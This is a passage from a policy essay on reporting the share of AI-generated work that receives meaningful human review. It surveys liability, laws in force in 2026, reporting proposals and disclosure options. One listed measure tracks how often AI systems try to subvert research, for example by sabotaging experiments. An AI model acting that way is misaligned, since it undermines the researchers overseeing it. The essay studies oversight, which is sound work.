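### Establishing responsibility after harm

Someone harmed by an AI output needs to know what happened to that output, and the company's average is poor evidence of that. Suppose the company meaningfully reviews 90% of its AI-generated work, those reviews catch 70% of errors, and errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed work. Out of 1,000 errors, 100 are in unreviewed work and 270 get past a reviewer. An error that reached a customer therefore has a 27% chance of coming from work that was never meaningfully reviewed, which wouldn't prove either side's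 case.

A court would need a record of the particular output in dispute, showing which version someone approved, what they checked and whether they could have changed the result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for this kind of evidence about each Uber driver. The DSA database can't supply it because no one can identify the post or the user from its entries.

The share could still be evidence of what managers knew. If a company's own assessors had found for a year that half of the payment team's approvals were nominal, a customer who was charged twice could argue that the company had ignored a known problem. A company that published a share of 90% when its records showed 50% might also have to answer for the false figure.

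This gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against measuring at all, which is an argument for making measurement compulsory in high-risk work. Protecting companies from claims because they had a high share of reviewed work would be a mistake, since people can still be harmed by the work that wasn't meaningfully reviewed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law, opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility.

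### What AI laws ask for in December 2026

The main laws on the most advanced AI models require developers to explain how they manage severe risks. These laws touch on companies' internal use of AI but do not require companies to report what share of AI-generated work received meaningful human review. Toner and colleagues found that the first transparency laws did not focus on how far AI had automated AI research, and that outsiders depended on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

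Developers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models send the EU's AI Office a report on each one. Each report must describe how the model is used, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, but a company can do this without counting anything.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. Developers must also regularly send a state agency summaries of any assessments of those internal risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, was amended to be similar. Neither law requires developers to report how much of their models' work people check.

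OpenAI uses one document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet requirements in both California and the EU. That saves effort, but such a document sets out procedures without showing how often staff followed them. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that rules taking effect only when a company releases a model to the public don't address the risks of using it privately to do research.

None of the US federal proposals has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Their main provisions concern evaluating models, not routine figures on human review. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside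 AI companies, where they might be able to examine review records.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports the same idea. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law that would put evaluators inside the labs, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the evaluators could see approval logs and question staff, they could estimate how much AI-generated work received meaningful human review, even if the company never published a figure. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

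### Proposals for compulsory reporting

OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Under its blueprint, companies would publish reports, with security details and trade secrets removed, and hire an independent auditor every year. They would also share measurements of self-improvement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Outside assessors would check those measurements periodically and would also look at how companies monitor AI internally. OpenAI's *AI policy window* repeats the call for shared measures. The share of AI-generated work that received meaningful human review would fit into such a system, although the blueprint does not propose reporting it.

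The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists duties without stating their order or prerequisites. The requirements include comparable transparency reports. Reporting under the DSA supports this criticism, since eight platforms filled in the same template without agreeing on what "automated" meant.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly combining the results into figures for the whole industry. They suggest starting with four measures:

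- how far companies rely on AI in high-stakes decisions
- how often AI systems try to subvert research, for example by sabotaging experiments
- how companies divide their computing power between activities
- what proportion of research spending goes on computing.

Their "oversight effectiveness retrospective", the measure closest to a review share, is not on the list. They say it would take companies more effort than any other oversight measure.

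The first measure may be a practical place to start. Staff would answer a short survey whenever they made a major decision, such as launching a training run. They would report whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and how people had overseen it. Companies make few decisions of this size, so a regulator could ask them to explain how people reviewed the AI's part in each one. The answers would be subjective, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations.

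### Secrecy, cost and false reassurance

Companies may object that review figures reveal how they work. Chan and colleagues rate the survey on high-stakes decisions as even more sensitive than their retrospective. A competitor would learn very little from a single percentage for a broad risk tier. Figures for each team might show where a company was short of staff, and a list of unreviewed systems could help an attacker, so those details are better shared only with auditors or regulators.

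Publishing only industry averages gives companies limited confidentiality, because so few of them build the most advanced models. If two labs' shares average 60% and one lab knows its own is 80%, it can work out that the other's is 40%. With five labs, each could work out only the average of the other four.

Small firms have a good case for lighter duties, because re-examining 200 approvals takes about as long at a small firm as at a large one. The DSA exempts micro and small enterprises from the annual report unless they run a very large platform. But size is a poor guide to harm. A ten-person company might use AI to write software that calculates insulin doses. A regulator could require that company to report figures only for its high-risk tier. That tier might have 40 changes a year, few enough for an outside expert to re-examine every one.

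The risk of false reassurance is harder to deal with. A review share of 95% can be true and still hide a poor catch rate, just as Facebook's accuracy hid its recall. Publishing the catch rate next to the share would help readers who look at both. Regulators can also be falsely reassured if well-formatted files arrive on time and nobody tests them. In March 2026 the Commission said the new reports brought "enhanced clarity", but by May Trujillo and colleagues had found compliance problems at all eight platforms. They cite *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), which re-examined the database around a major election, as evidence that earlier problems had persisted.

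### The case against prescribing human involvement

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it was too early for the law to require particular ways of supervising agents. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions than beginners but interrupt the agent more often. If they are watching the work and stepping in when necessary, a law requiring them to approve every action would, in Anthropic's words, "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively.

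The argument is convincing against requiring people to approve every action. People who have to approve hundreds of prompts a day stop reading them, and Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission prompts by reflex. Most of the actions in Anthropic's sample probably didn't need a person's approval either. It estimated that only 0.8% of them were irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

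But 0.8% of nearly a million actions is about 8,000. A rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would cause much less friction, and people might pay more attention to a request they rarely saw. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, because agents that need less supervision are easier to sell.

Anthropic's evidence on how users shift away from approvals comes mainly from programming, where work is unusually easy to check. Anthropic says the shift may be slower, or take a different form, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. For decisions about individuals, data protection law already distinguishes between meaningful human involvement and none.

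People in a position to intervene may also fail to do so, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies may skip oversight because of cost or negligence. Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing with the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, was well placed to find them but didn't. He would still have met a legal requirement that someone be in a position to intervene.

Requiring companies to report how much AI-generated work people meaningfully reviewed would not dictate how people work with an agent, because a program can count as reviewed even if nobody watched the agent write it. A required minimum share is harder to defend because it could force companies to have people review work that automated review checks better. A minimum would make sense only for high-risk work where there is good evidence that people catch errors that software misses.

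### Public, confidential or auditor-only

The choice of who sees the figures affects both what companies will reveal and who can find the mistakes.

| | Public | Confidential to a regulator | Auditors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the readers could see | Definitions, shares and catch rates for each risk tier, breaches of limits | The same for each team or system, with the underlying counts | Logs, transcripts, the sampled work and the people who reviewed it |
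| What it would suit best | Following trends | Comparing companies and choosing whom to inspect | Checking conditions and investigating harm |
| Main weakness | Gives companies the most reason to flatter the figure | Outsiders can't tell whether the regulator acts on what it learns | Depends on the auditors' independence |

Experience with the DSA is a good reason to publish the figure. Trujillo and colleagues could expose the contradictions because both sets of data were public. If the platforms had filed everything in confidence, the Commission's staff would have had to find the problems, and nobody outside would have known whether they had looked.

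Confidential reporting would get more detail from companies, but the agency receiving it would need people who could interpret it. OpenAI's blueprint says CAISI needs secure funding, more flexible hiring and technical expertise before it takes on major new duties. Until then, confidential reports could go unread.

Auditors are the only readers listed in the table who could judge whether an approval followed a meaningful review, because they would see the work and could question the reviewer. The public would have to rely on the auditors' conclusion, which would deserve less trust if the company had chosen and paid the auditors.

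The three kinds of disclosure could be introduced in stages. Auditors would first re-examine samples at several companies and compare grades until they agreed on what counts as a meaningful review for each kind of work. Regulators would then collect figures in confidence for a year or two to learn which differences between companies were real. Companies would have to publish their figures only after that. Starting with publication would be quicker, but the public might get another eight reports in which the same words mean different things.
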